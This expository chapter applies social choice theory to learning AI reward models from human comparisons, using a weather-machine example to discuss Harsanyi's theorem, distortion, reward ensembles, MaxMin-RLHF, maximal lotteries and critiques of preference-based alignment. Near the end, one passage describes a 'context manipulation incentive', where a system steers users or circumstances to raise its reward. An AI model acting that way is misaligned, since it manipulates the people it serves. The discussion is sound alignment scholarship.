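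Harsanyi's conditions rule out some attractive alternatives to adding up utilities. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Shapira and colleagues compare the sum with a rule that ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives them 1 and 1. The first ranks higher by the sum, and the second ranks higher by the worst-off rule. Now add a third outcome that gives them 0 and 3, and toss a fair coin between the first and the third. Each person's average utility is 1.5, so both prefer the toss to getting 1 for certain. But someone gets 0 whichever way the coin lands, so a society that averages the worst-off person's utility over the two results rejects the toss, even though everyone prefers it.

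If everyone's utilities have equal weight, the weighted sum amounts to average utility. Suppose the people of the valley have these utilities:

| Group | Share of people | Rain | Sun | Snow | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40% | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Holidaymakers | 35% | 80 | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Skiers | 25% | 60 | 55 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | | 83 | 60.75 | 64.5 | 0 |

Rain's average is 0.4 × 100 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 83. It leads clearly because it matters a great deal to the farmers, while the holidaymakers don't mind it much. Sun, which gets the highest reward from the Bradley–Terry fit, has the lowest average of the three.

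### Objections to the weighted sum

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. The table gives everyone equal weight, on a scale where each person's best outcome is worth 100 and their worst is worth 0. This assumes snow is worth as much to a skier on a weekend trip as rain is to a farmer whose income depends on it, which is already an interpersonal comparison. If the developer counted each farmer's utility at 40% of its value, rain's total would fall to 59 and snow would win with 59.7.

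Harsanyi had argued for equal weights by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the valley. This observer would want the weather with the highest average utility. But the observer still has to judge whether being a farmer in the rain is better than being a skier in the snow, so the thought experiment relies on an interpersonal comparison that it doesn't supply.

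The weights could instead come from past decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues show how to learn a policymaker's apparent welfare function, including its weights, from their choices between policies. They prove that the number of choices needed grows at most slightly faster than the number of people. But the method requires estimates of how much utility each policy gives each person, which they acknowledge may be difficult to obtain. It would also reproduce the policymaker's weights even if they were unfair.

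In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that the weighted sum ignores fairness. Suppose a flood is unavoidable, and the machine can only choose which of two identical villages it hits. Society has no reason to prefer flooding one over the other. Independence, the von Neumann–Morgenstern condition about mixing lotteries, then requires society to be indifferent between tossing a coin and flooding either village for certain. Many people would find the toss fairer, because it gives both villages a chance of being spared.

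Defenders of the theorem can reply that being flooded after a fair toss is a different outcome from being flooded on someone's orders. If people mind unfair treatment, their utilities should include it, and the toss will then have the higher sum. The same kind of redescription removed Maurice's cycle, and it has the same weakness, because someone has to decide which differences between outcomes count. Without the redescription, a machine that maximises one reward can never gain by tossing, because an average of two rewards can't be higher than both of them.

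Sen questioned whether the numbers in the sum measure welfare at all. The farmers' utility of 30 for sun comes from a standard gamble, in which they ranked certain sun equal to a 30% chance of rain and a 70% chance of flood. If the farmers became much more cautious about gambling, they might demand a 95% chance of rain, and their utility for sun would rise to 95. Sun's average would then rise from 60.75 to 86.75 and overtake rain's 83, even though sun and rain might benefit the farmers exactly as much as before.

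Harsanyi thought that the risks people accept reveal how much they care about an outcome, because people will risk more for what matters more to them. That is often true, but some people also dislike risk more than others, and choices between lotteries reflect both how much people care and how much they dislike risk. If the utilities inferred from these choices don't measure welfare, the theorem still implies that society should maximise a weighted sum of them, but not that doing so maximises total welfare.

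The theorem also assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Suppose half the people in another town want rain and the other half want sun. Everyone values the town's present mixed weather at 70. A new setting on their machine would bring a whole season of either rain or sun, worth 100 to the half who wanted it and 0 to the rest. Each half is 80% sure it will get the weather it wants, so it values the new setting at 80. Everyone prefers to switch, but whichever weather arrives, the average utility will be 50 instead of 70.

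The two halves agree only because they disagree about the facts, so at least one half must be wrong about them. Philippe Mongin, who later called such cases spurious unanimity, proved in 1995 that they lead to a general impossibility. If people's beliefs and utilities both differ enough, society can respect unanimous preferences and maximise average utility, using its own beliefs about the probabilities, only by copying a single person. A natural response is to respect unanimous preferences only when people also agree about the probabilities. A developer could do this by asking people to compare outcomes instead of policies and leaving the probabilities to experts. But annotators who compare two pieces of medical advice have to guess what each would lead to, so their answers mix beliefs with values.

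### Why rankings can't supply the sum

Even a developer who accepts the sum, with equal weights, still needs people's utilities. Here is another set of utilities for the valley:

| Group | Share of people | Rain | Sun | Snow | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 40% | 100 | 95 | 20 | 0 |
| Holidaymakers | 35% | 10 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skiers | 25% | 50 | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | | 56 | 83 | 50.5 | 0 |

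Each group ranks the outcomes as before, but sun now has the highest average and rain's is much lower. The farmers barely care whether they get rain or sun, while the holidaymakers strongly dislike rain.

If people always answer according to their rankings, both sets of utilities produce the same answers. Any method that uses only those answers must give the same result for both, so it must be wrong about at least one. Labeling each answer "farmer", "holidaymaker" or "skier" wouldn't help, because each group's ranking is the same in both cases. Agreeing on a common scale wouldn't help either, because everyone's best outcome is already worth 100 and their worst 0.

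Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit for every method that turns comparisons into scores without using chance. Even with unlimited answers about every pair, each such method has some population for which its scores don't rank the outcomes by average utility. The valley is an example for any such method, because the correct order is rain, snow, sun for the first set of utilities and sun, rain, snow for the second, and one set of scores can't match both.

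People who sometimes waver reveal more. Suppose each person's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model based on their own utilities, so that they choose almost at random between outcomes they value almost equally. If *u* is a person's utility on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that they choose *x* over *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),$$

where σ is the usual S-shaped function and β sets how reliably people choose the outcome they value more. (This β is unrelated to the penalty strength in the training pipeline.) If β is 5, farmers choose rain over sun 97% of the time with the first set of utilities, but only 56% of the time with the second. In the whole valley, the share choosing rain over sun is 62% in the first case and 38% in the second, so the developer can tell them apart.

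The wavering helps because it shows how strong each preference is. If each person answered many times and β were the same for everyone, a developer could work out the gaps between each person's utilities. But if each person answers only once and anonymously, the developer sees only the average of many S-shaped curves, which isn't always enough to recover the average utility.

### How much welfare can be lost?

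If no method can always find the outcome with the highest average utility, a developer might settle for one that never falls too far short. Voting theorists measure a method's worst-case shortfall by its distortion. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define this as the highest possible ratio, over all populations, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, while one with a distortion of 2 achieves only half of it in the worst case.

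Suppose we know everyone's ranking in the valley, and that each person's best outcome is worth 100 and a flood 0, but nothing else about their utilities. If the machine chooses rain, the worst case is that holidaymakers and skiers get almost nothing from it, while farmers value snow almost as highly as rain. Snow would then average almost 100 and rain about 40, a ratio of 2.5. The same reasoning gives worst ratios of about 2.9 for sun and 4 for snow. By this standard rain is the safest single choice, even though sun comes out ahead in the Bradley–Terry fit.

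Without a common scale, the loss has no limit. The farmers might care so little about the weather that even rain is worth almost nothing to them, while snow is worth a great deal to everyone else. Choosing rain would then lose nearly all the available utility. The classic theory of distortion, which assumes that people always answer according to their rankings, avoids this by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale. Even in that theory, the Borda rule has infinite distortion, because it can choose an outcome that nobody ranks first, which might be worth nothing to anyone.

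Gölz and colleagues get finite limits by assuming that answers follow the formula above, with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same β for everyone. They first consider a developer who is free to choose any outcome, with no penalty for straying from the starting system. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

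when the number of outcomes is large. For Bradley–Terry fitting, they prove that the distortion is higher than *D*(β) if there are at least three outcomes, but no higher than its square.

| β | Chance of choosing an outcome worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower limit for any method, *D*(β) | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry fitting, *D*(β)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
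| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

As β grows, the lower limit on any method's distortion approaches β/2, while the distortion of Bradley–Terry fitting is at least about β. Nash learning, which chooses its answers directly from the comparisons, achieves the limit. The limit also applies when each person makes several comparisons, as long as the method doesn't favour an outcome that loses to every other by majority. A method without that restriction might learn more from the pattern of each person's answers.

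The loss occurs because the S-shaped curve is steepest in the middle, so widening a tiny gap in utility changes people's choices more than widening a large gap by the same amount. *D*(β) is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope between gaps of 0 and 1, so it measures how much comparisons can exaggerate weak preferences relative to strong ones.

Suppose β is 5 and a machine can produce many kinds of weather. Just under 20% of people value snow at 1 and everything else at 0. The others value snow at 0 and every other kind of weather at 0.1. The snow lovers almost always choose snow, while the rest choose it 38% of the time because they hardly care. Overall, snow wins exactly half of its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly, because everyone values those outcomes equally. The data therefore don't distinguish snow from the rest, although its average utility is about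 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. Any choice based on the data is a guess, and with many kinds of weather it will almost always be wrong. If the majority cared even less, the ratio of these averages would get closer to 2.53.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the penalty for straying from the starting system can make the distortion of Bradley–Terry fitting grow exponentially with β. We can adapt their construction to a choice between sun, cloud and hail, with a β of 10. Almost everyone values sun at 1, cloud at 0.1 and hail at 0. But two people in every 10,000 are storm-chasers, who value hail at 1 and sun and cloud at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve sun, and fewer than one in 100,000 is between cloud and hail.

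Hail beats sun in about 25 of every 100,000 comparisons, mainly because of the storm-chasers, and cloud beats sun in about 22. The fit therefore gives hail a slightly higher reward than cloud. This matters if the starting system almost never produces sun, which has by far the highest reward, and the penalty keeps sun rare. Training then moves the machine towards hail, although cloud's average utility is about 500 times as high. The developer hardly ever asks people to compare hail and cloud directly, but if asked, they would choose cloud 73% of the time.

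Chatbot Arena uses the same fit to rank chatbots. If its users want different things, the top-ranked chatbot could be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also show that for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, the loss has no limit even for a fixed β. They consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena because it shows new and highly ranked models more often.

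All these limits rely on a strong interpersonal comparison. Giving everyone the same β assumes that a farmer and a skier who waver equally often between two outcomes have the same amount at stake. But an indecisive farmer may waver over a choice that decides whether the farm survives, while a confident skier may always give the same answer about something trivial. The model would then count the skier's preference as stronger.

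Distortion also describes the worst case, and real losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one comparison per person, which followed that person's ratings exactly. This makes β infinite, so the theory offers no guarantee. They calculated the ratio for each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise. The ratio compares a group's average utility with the best average it could get from one fixed mix of coffees.

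With Nash learning, the ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for an untrained system that served the four coffees equally often. Training raised the average for the whole population but left several groups worse off than no training. Brodkey and colleagues' own method, which can serve different groups different mixes, reduced the worst ratio to 1.08. These losses are mild, but most people don't feel strongly about a cup of coffee, and someone who dislikes one loses much less than a farmer whose crop fails.

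## What can be used in place of a single reward?

An outcome is private if each person can have a different one, and shared if everybody has to live with the same one. The valley's weather is shared because the machine makes one weather for everybody. A chatbot's answers can be private, since it can tell a student who needs the Pell Grant about it and give a wealthier student a different answer. If the weather were private, every group could have its favourite, and average utility would be 100 under either of the valley's two sets of utilities. Because it is shared, the best possible average is 83, from rain under the first set and from sun under the second.

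Several reward functions can replace a single one when people want different outcomes that affect only themselves. When people share an outcome, somebody still has to combine those rewards or choose by another rule, such as protecting the worst-off group or drawing lots.

### An ensemble that splits as people do

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of rewards, or ensemble, and give each reward a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the rewards that favour the first answer equals the share of people who prefer it. The error is the average of

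$$\big(\hat p(a,b)-p(a,b)\big)^2$$

over pairs of answers, where *p* is the share of people who prefer *a* to *b*, and *p̂* is the weight of the rewards that do.

For the valley's three ordinary kinds of weather, the best ensembles of each size are:

| Rankings in the ensemble | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, sun, snow | 100% | 0.182 |
| Rain, sun, snow; and snow, sun, rain | 60%, 40% | 0.022 |
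| The three groups' own rankings | 40%, 35%, 25% | 0 |

Nobody in the valley holds the second ranking in the two-member ensemble, so a reward can improve the fit without representing anyone. With three members, the fit recovers the three groups, even if the data don't include names. Only 40% of people prefer rain to snow, so at most 40% can rank rain first. By the same reasoning, at most 35% can rank sun first and at most 25% can rank snow first. These limits add up to 100%, so each group's share must equal its limit.

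In most populations, the shares preferring each outcome in a pair don't reveal the groups' rankings. Suppose every pair in another town splits evenly. Half the people might rank rain, sun, snow and the other half snow, sun, rain, so that sun is nobody's favourite. Or half might rank sun, rain, snow and the other half snow, rain, sun, so that sun is the favourite of half the town. Both cases produce the same shares for every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore aim for any ensemble that matches the shares, and don't claim to find the real groups.

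A small ensemble can come fairly close to perfect calibration. If a developer could pick *k* people at random and weight their rewards equally, the expected squared error for a pair would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is at most 1/(4*k*). With 25 people, the typical gap would be at most 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient method can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble, even for a single prompt, if P ≠ NP (a standard conjecture in computer science).

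One method builds an ensemble of reward models one at a time. The first model learns from the share of annotators who preferred each outcome, whereas developers often keep only the majority's verdict. The next model learns from the remaining errors, and the method then readjusts all the weights.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgements of each pair, though one of the datasets used scores from models instead of people. The benchmark was the error of a single reward that always sided with the majority, which is the lowest error any single reward could have. Ensembles of two to four rewards had lower error than this on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six rewards. The rewards also ranked new answers differently. On MultiPref, the correlations between their rankings ranged from −0.33 to 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings.

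The benchmark measures only which answer a reward ranks first. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model also predicts what share of people prefer each answer, and those predictions might be closer to the real shares. But a system trained on it would still be optimized for one set of scores, while an ensemble allows several systems, each optimized for a different set.

Each extra reward has to be trained, and so does a language model that uses it. The method also needs several judgements of the same pair of answers, which Ouyang and colleagues mostly didn't collect. Once the models are trained, the developer can show users several answers, merge the answers into one, let users choose a system, or pick a system at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues add that on highly contested questions, a neutral answer or no answer may be better than one that reflects public opinion.

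### Rewards for groups and individuals

A more direct method is to sort annotators into groups by their demographics or their answers, and fit a reward to each group. In Brodkey and colleagues' study of coffee drinkers, serving different mixes to different groups worked well. But the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and each extra group leaves less data for the others.

Going further, a developer could give each person a reward of their own. Nobody answers enough questions to train one from scratch, so these methods build personal rewards from shared components. If φ(*x*) is a list of numbers that describes outcome *x*, person *i*'s reward is

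$$r_i(x)=\sum_j k_{ij}\,\big(w_j\cdot\phi(x)\big),$$

where each *w*ⱼ is a direction in which outcomes can differ, such as wetter or warmer, and *k*ᵢⱼ is how much weight person *i* gives it. The directions come from everyone's data, so the developer has to learn only a few weights for each new person.

In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) find the directions without knowing who gave which answer. A program first converts each recorded stretch of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison, they subtract the rejected behaviour's list from the chosen one's. They then use principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these differences vary. They keep each direction and its opposite, since some people want more of what others want less of.

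A new user then answers some comparisons. Each direction's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the user's answers. If the direction "wetter" gives each of a farmer's answers an 80% chance, its opposite gives each a 20% chance, and with only those two directions the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. The training data can be anonymous because these new answers all come from one known person.

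The researchers tested the method on simulated robots, with users who each wanted a different task done. In a simulated kitchen, for example, one user wanted the microwave open and another wanted the kettle moved.

| Possible kitchen tasks | Measure | Single reward | Anonymous data | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Preferences predicted | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | Tasks completed | 27% | 33% | 83% |
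| 3 | Preferences predicted | 53% | 83% | 84% |
| 3 | Tasks completed | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | Preferences predicted | 55% | 72% | 78% |
| 4 | Tasks completed | 0% | 5% | 66% |

Anonymous data were enough to predict users' preferences, but usually not enough to complete the task. A personal reward can be accurate on recorded behaviour and still lead to poor behaviour when a robot trains on it. The method did better with a simulated arm that reached for one of four targets. It predicted 93.5% of preferences from anonymous data, compared with 54.7% for a single reward, and the arm's movements also scored clearly higher. When training left out one type of user, the method still predicted 94.3% of that user's preferences after 30 questions.

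Training the anonymous version for a simulated humanoid also took only 14 seconds, while an earlier method that relies on annotators' identities took about five hours. But the developer has to choose the number of directions in advance, and these users were much simpler than real people because each cared about only one goal.

### What personal rewards leave unsettled

Giving each person their own reward function removes the conflict when an outcome affects only that person. A chatbot that knows one reader wants a short poem and another wants a long one can satisfy both. When an outcome is shared, personal rewards only postpone the conflict. In the valley, the machine could learn every resident's reward perfectly and still have to choose between rain and sun. A flood warning system for a whole town also has to use one threshold for sounding the alarm, even though some residents hate false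 alarms and others fear drowning. Personal rewards do make the conflict visible, because the developer has to say how to weigh one person's reward against another's.

Many outcomes fall between the two. If a chatbot helps a user write a convincing false rumour about a neighbour, the answer goes to the user but harms the neighbour. A personal reward doesn't include that harm unless the user cares about it.

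Giving people what they choose may be bad for them, even when nobody else is affected. Halpern and colleagues' survey reports that personalisation risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing the views they already hold. If a user tends to pick answers that agree with them, their personal reward will favour agreement. The chatbot then agrees more often, and the user sees fewer reasons to change their mind, so their later choices seem to confirm the reward.

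One reply is that a single reward also entrenches preferences, those of the majority. Another is that somebody has to decide which preferences are bad, and a developer may not be the right person. These replies are weaker when users would later reject their own choices, as did the customers who ordered coats on cold days and then returned them.

A small ensemble is a compromise because users can choose among a few viewpoints but can't have one tailored to them. Halpern and colleagues give this as a reason to keep ensembles small, and they prove that an ensemble can do without extreme members. Suppose a developer removes from a perfectly calibrated ensemble every reward that disagrees with the population more than five times as often as the best single reward would. The removed rewards can hold at most a quarter of the weight, and removing them creates a typical error of at most 25 percentage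 points. This guarantee is loose, and the rule would also remove harmless unusual tastes.

### Protecting the worst-off group

For a shared outcome, one way to combine several rewards is to make the lowest of them as high as possible. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024 under the name MaxMin-RLHF. If *r*₉ is group *g*'s reward and π gives the probability of each outcome, the aim is

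$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{g}\ \sum_x \pi(x)\,r_g(x).$$

Under the valley's first set of utilities, rain is the best single choice by this standard, because every group gets at least 60 from it. The machine can do better by mixing two kinds of weather.

| Weather | Farmers | Holidaymakers | Skiers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rain | 100 | 80 | 60 | 83 |
| Rain two-thirds of the time, snow one-third | 73.3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.8 |

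The skiers gain about 13 points, while the farmers lose about 27 and the average falls by about 6. The result would be the same if skiers made up only 1% of the valley, because the rule doesn't depend on group size.

The rule also relies on a strong interpersonal comparison. Only differences between scores affect a Bradley–Terry fit, so subtracting 50 from all the holidaymakers' scores wouldn't change its predictions. But the holidaymakers would look badly off, and the rule would choose sun 78% of the time, rain 22% and snow never. The developer therefore has to fix each group's zero point before "worst-off" means anything. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that methods of this kind generally also require knowing each annotator's group, which often hasn't been recorded.

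A simpler rule, which needs neither utilities nor groups, is to choose the outcome that the fewest people rank last. *Optimal Voting* (2026) proves that, in a large population with utilities drawn at random from certain distributions, this is the best points-based voting rule on average for the worst-off person. If we leave out the flood, 25% of people in the valley rank sun last, 35% rain and 40% snow, so the rule chooses sun. Sun is a good choice under the second set of utilities, where it gives every group at least 40, but a poor one under the first, where it gives the farmers only 30. The proof is about averages over many possible populations, so it doesn't rule out a bad result in the valley.

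### Choosing by lottery

A developer can also do without scores altogether and work directly with the shares of people who prefer each outcome in each pair. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the outcomes that no rival can beat on average. If we draw one outcome from the lottery and another from any rival set of probabilities, people are at least as likely to prefer the first. In symbols, a lottery π is maximal if, for every rival π′,

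$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a)\,\pi'(b)\,\big[P(a\succ b)-P(b\succ a)\big]\;\ge\;0.$$

Such a lottery always exists, for the same reason that rock-paper-scissors has an unbeatable strategy of playing each move a third of the time. In the valley, the probabilities are unequal because the majorities differ in size. Rain beats sun by 30 points, sun beats snow by 50, and snow beats rain by 20. In a cycle of three, each outcome's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so sun gets 20%, rain 50% and snow 30%.

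To check this, we can compare the lottery with each kind of weather. An outcome compared with itself counts as a tie.

| Rival | Prefer the lottery's draw to the rival |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.2 × 50% + 0.5 × 65% + 0.3 × 25% = 50% |
| Rain | 0.2 × 35% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 50% |
| Snow | 0.2 × 75% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.3 × 50% = 50% |
| Flood | 100% |

No single kind of weather does better than a tie, so no mixture of them can either.

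If one outcome beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the Borda score favours a different outcome. Two people rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red gets 7 Borda points and blue 6, so an ordinary fitted reward favours red. The maximal lottery always picks blue, because three of the five people like it best. Removing green would make blue the Borda winner too, but it wouldn't affect the lottery.

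A chatbot has too many possible answers for anyone to calculate such a lottery directly. Nash learning from human feedback approximates it through self-play. A preference model takes two answers and predicts how many people would prefer the first. Training then adjusts the system so that its answers win more of these comparisons against answers from other versions of itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the method's solution is a maximal lottery, at least when there is no penalty for straying from the starting system. The solution also has the lowest distortion possible when each person makes one comparison.

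The lottery doesn't divide the weather in proportion to people's preferences. Holidaymakers make up 35% of the valley but get sun only 20% of the time. If the machine could make only rain and sun, the 65% who prefer rain would always get it. Kim and colleagues point out that this would still happen if only 50.1% preferred rain, and that a tiny change in opinion could then switch the weather from constant rain to constant sun.

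Maximal lotteries can also make an outcome more likely when some people rank it lower. Suppose an eighth of the farmers, or 5% of everyone, falsely claim to prefer sun to rain, their favourite. Rain's margin over sun falls from 30 points to 20, yet rain becomes more likely, with the new lottery giving it 56% and sun and snow 22% each.

Kim and colleagues prefer a method that uses the pairwise shares to estimate how many people could rank each outcome first, then gives each outcome a probability at least roughly in proportion to that estimate. The method is modelled on a rule that picks a person at random and grants their first choice. In the valley, that rule would give 40% rain, 35% sun and 25% snow, the same as drawing from the calibrated ensemble. Nobody could gain by naming a false favourite. But the rule uses only first choices, so it could often choose an outcome that most people detest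 over one that everybody likes almost as much as their favourite.

### Is it acceptable to draw lots for the weather?

If the machine sets the weather every week, drawing lots gives everyone a turn. Over 100 weeks, the maximal lottery would produce roughly 50 weeks of rain, 30 of snow and 20 of sun. A published timetable with the same proportions would probably be better, since farmers could plan around it.

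A reward that scores each week separately can't express this wish for turns. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two people. Someone with egalitarian values may not mind who gets which good, as long as each person gets one. Comparisons about one good alone can't reveal that preference, because it concerns how both goods are distributed.

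Drawing lots is harder to defend if the choice is made only once. In 30% of draws, the machine would make snow, although 75% of people would rather have sun. The lottery also doesn't account for how much each outcome matters to people. Under the first set of utilities it averages 73, compared with 83 for certain rain, and under the second it averages about 60, compared with 83 for certain sun. A developer who knew which set was right would have no reason to draw lots. One who knows only the rankings could see the lottery as a hedge, but a weak one, because always choosing sun would average about 61 under the first set and 83 under the second, so even its lower average is about the same as the lottery's.

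The best case for choosing by lot is Diamond's example of two identical villages, one of which must be flooded. But suppose the villages have equal populations, and the flood would drown people in one and only wet the cellars in the other. Tossing a coin would then be deeply wrong. If everyone wants their own village spared, preferences still split evenly, so a maximal lottery treats this case the same as Diamond's. Maximal lotteries therefore suit repeated choices with modest stakes better than a single choice about a disaster.

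### What richer questions reveal

Many of these difficulties come from asking each person too few questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how much a second question would add. It assumes that each person's utility for an outcome is a weighted sum of the outcome's features, and scales each person's vector of weights, θ, to length 1.

Suppose days differ only in warmth and brightness. A developer asks each person to compare two days that differ in some randomly chosen combination of the two, written as an arrow *q* of length 1. Let *s* be 1 if the person prefers the day that lies further along the arrow, and −1 otherwise. If people answer according to their utilities, then on average the sideways parts of the arrows cancel out, leaving

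$$\text{average of } s\,q=\frac{2}{\pi}\times\text{average of }\theta.$$

The average weights determine the average utility of any day, so one anonymous answer per person is enough to find the day with the highest average.

This is consistent with the proofs that comparisons can't reveal average utility, because it relies on extra assumptions. Scaling every θ to length 1 treats everyone as caring equally strongly overall, which is an interpersonal comparison. The developer must also be able to ask about any combination of features. The valley has only four outcomes, so its two sets of utilities would still produce the same answers.

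One answer per person doesn't show how far people differ. Suppose half of one town wants warmth and the other half wants cold, and nobody there minds how bright it is. In a second town, half the people want bright days and half want dull ones, and nobody minds the temperature. Every comparison splits evenly in both towns. But the developer could ask each person two questions:

1. Do you prefer a warm, bright day or a cold, dull one?
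2. Do you prefer a warm, dull day or a cold, bright one?

In the first town, each person chooses either the warm day both times or the cold day both times. In the second, each person chooses the warm day once and the cold day once. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, and that this holds even if people answer with Bradley–Terry noise. A single question can also be enough if people answer only when their preference is strong.

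A developer who knows the distribution of utility across people can take inequality into account, for example by maximising average utility minus α times the standard deviation. Suppose one outcome gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2, but with α equal to 1, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. Collecting the data takes little extra work, as long as the developer records which two answers came from the same person.

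Asking people to choose the best of three outcomes can reveal differences that pairwise comparisons miss. Every pair splits evenly in both possible populations of the town, but their best-of-three choices differ. If half the people rank rain, sun, snow and the other half rank snow, sun, rain, nobody picks sun. If half rank sun, rain, snow and the other half rank snow, rain, sun, half the people pick sun. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify essentially the whole model of people's hidden utilities, under certain assumptions about its structure. Annotators have to read three answers instead of two, but many already rank four or more, so developers may only need to stop breaking those rankings into pairs.

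Response times take no extra effort to collect, and the same survey reports that they can indicate how strong a preference is. A farmer who values rain at 100 and sun at 30 should choose quickly, while one who values them at 100 and 95 may hesitate. Response times would then distinguish the valley's two sets of utilities, which consistent answers can't do, however many are collected. A link between hesitation and weak preference also fits Keswani and colleagues' finding that people changed their answers more often when they had taken longer to decide.

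To infer utilities from response times, though, the developer has to assume a fixed relationship between the difference in utility between two options and the time people take to choose. People also take longer when an answer is long, when they read slowly or when they are interrupted. And if skiers simply decide faster than farmers, a method that assumes the same relationship for everyone will make skiers appear to care more.

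## Are rankings the right thing to build a reward from?

Even if everyone in the valley agreed on a fair rule for combining their rankings, the result would be a good reward for the weather machine only if people's answers showed what they wanted and getting it was good. Either condition can fail even when every ranking is complete, transitive and stable. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly question developers' tendency to assume that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values.

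### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject four assumptions that they find throughout the field:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
2. Rational agents maximise average utility, so AI systems should too.
3. To be aligned with one person, a system should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
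4. To be aligned with many people, it should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Their main objection to the first is that preferences come from reasons, which a ranking leaves out. One farmer may want rain for the crop, and another because it sounds pleasant on the roof. Both rank rain above sun, but after the harvest only the second still wants rain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by several separate values, weighs those judgements against one another where possible, and then makes a choice, which is the only stage a comparison records.

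They dispute the second assumption, arguing that rational people can have gaps in their rankings and that the theory doesn't explain which preferences are worth having. For example, someone who ranked a flood above all other weather could still meet all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

The third assumption causes problems when a system serves someone over a long period. The dry-soil farmer values rain 10 more than sun on dry soil, and 2 less on moist soil. Comparisons within each context reveal only these gaps, so a developer might give rain and sun scores of 5 and −5 on dry soil, and −1 and 1 on moist soil. A machine that always picks the better weather then scores 5 in a dry week and 1 in a moist one. If it could also drain the fields, it would score highest by draining them every week and then making rain, which no farmer would want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a context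 manipulation incentive. A chatbot with the same incentive might steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The researchers suggest building systems that don't rank one context against another, but admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

The case against the fourth assumption begins with what annotators are asked. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes out copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure enjoyment, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write them out, because the users weren't judging the writers' rights.

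The paper covers many topics and doesn't aim to prove any one thesis decisively. It accepts rewards for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. It objects to using preferences as the target for systems with a much wider scope.

### When satisfying a preference does no good

A driver hurrying home in a storm prefers a short road through a ford to a long detour because he wrongly thinks the water is ankle-deep. It is deep enough to carry the car away, so a navigation system that satisfies his preference may drown him.

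Harsanyi's answer was to count only the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. He defended this in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). This approach works well for the driver, who would change his mind if the system told him the depth. It is harder to apply when we can't ask the person again and have to guess what they would want.

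Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that excluding rash or excited choices makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. For example, a skier who knows the avalanche risk and still wants to ski may be rash, or may just love skiing. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng accepts that overriding people's actual preferences can have bad side effects, but thinks informed preferences should take priority where ignorance matters more than those effects. He gives the wide support for adding fluoride to water as an example.

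Information may not help people whose preferences have adapted to deprivation. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the same point about poverty. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of India whose village had no reliable clean water. They showed no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation.

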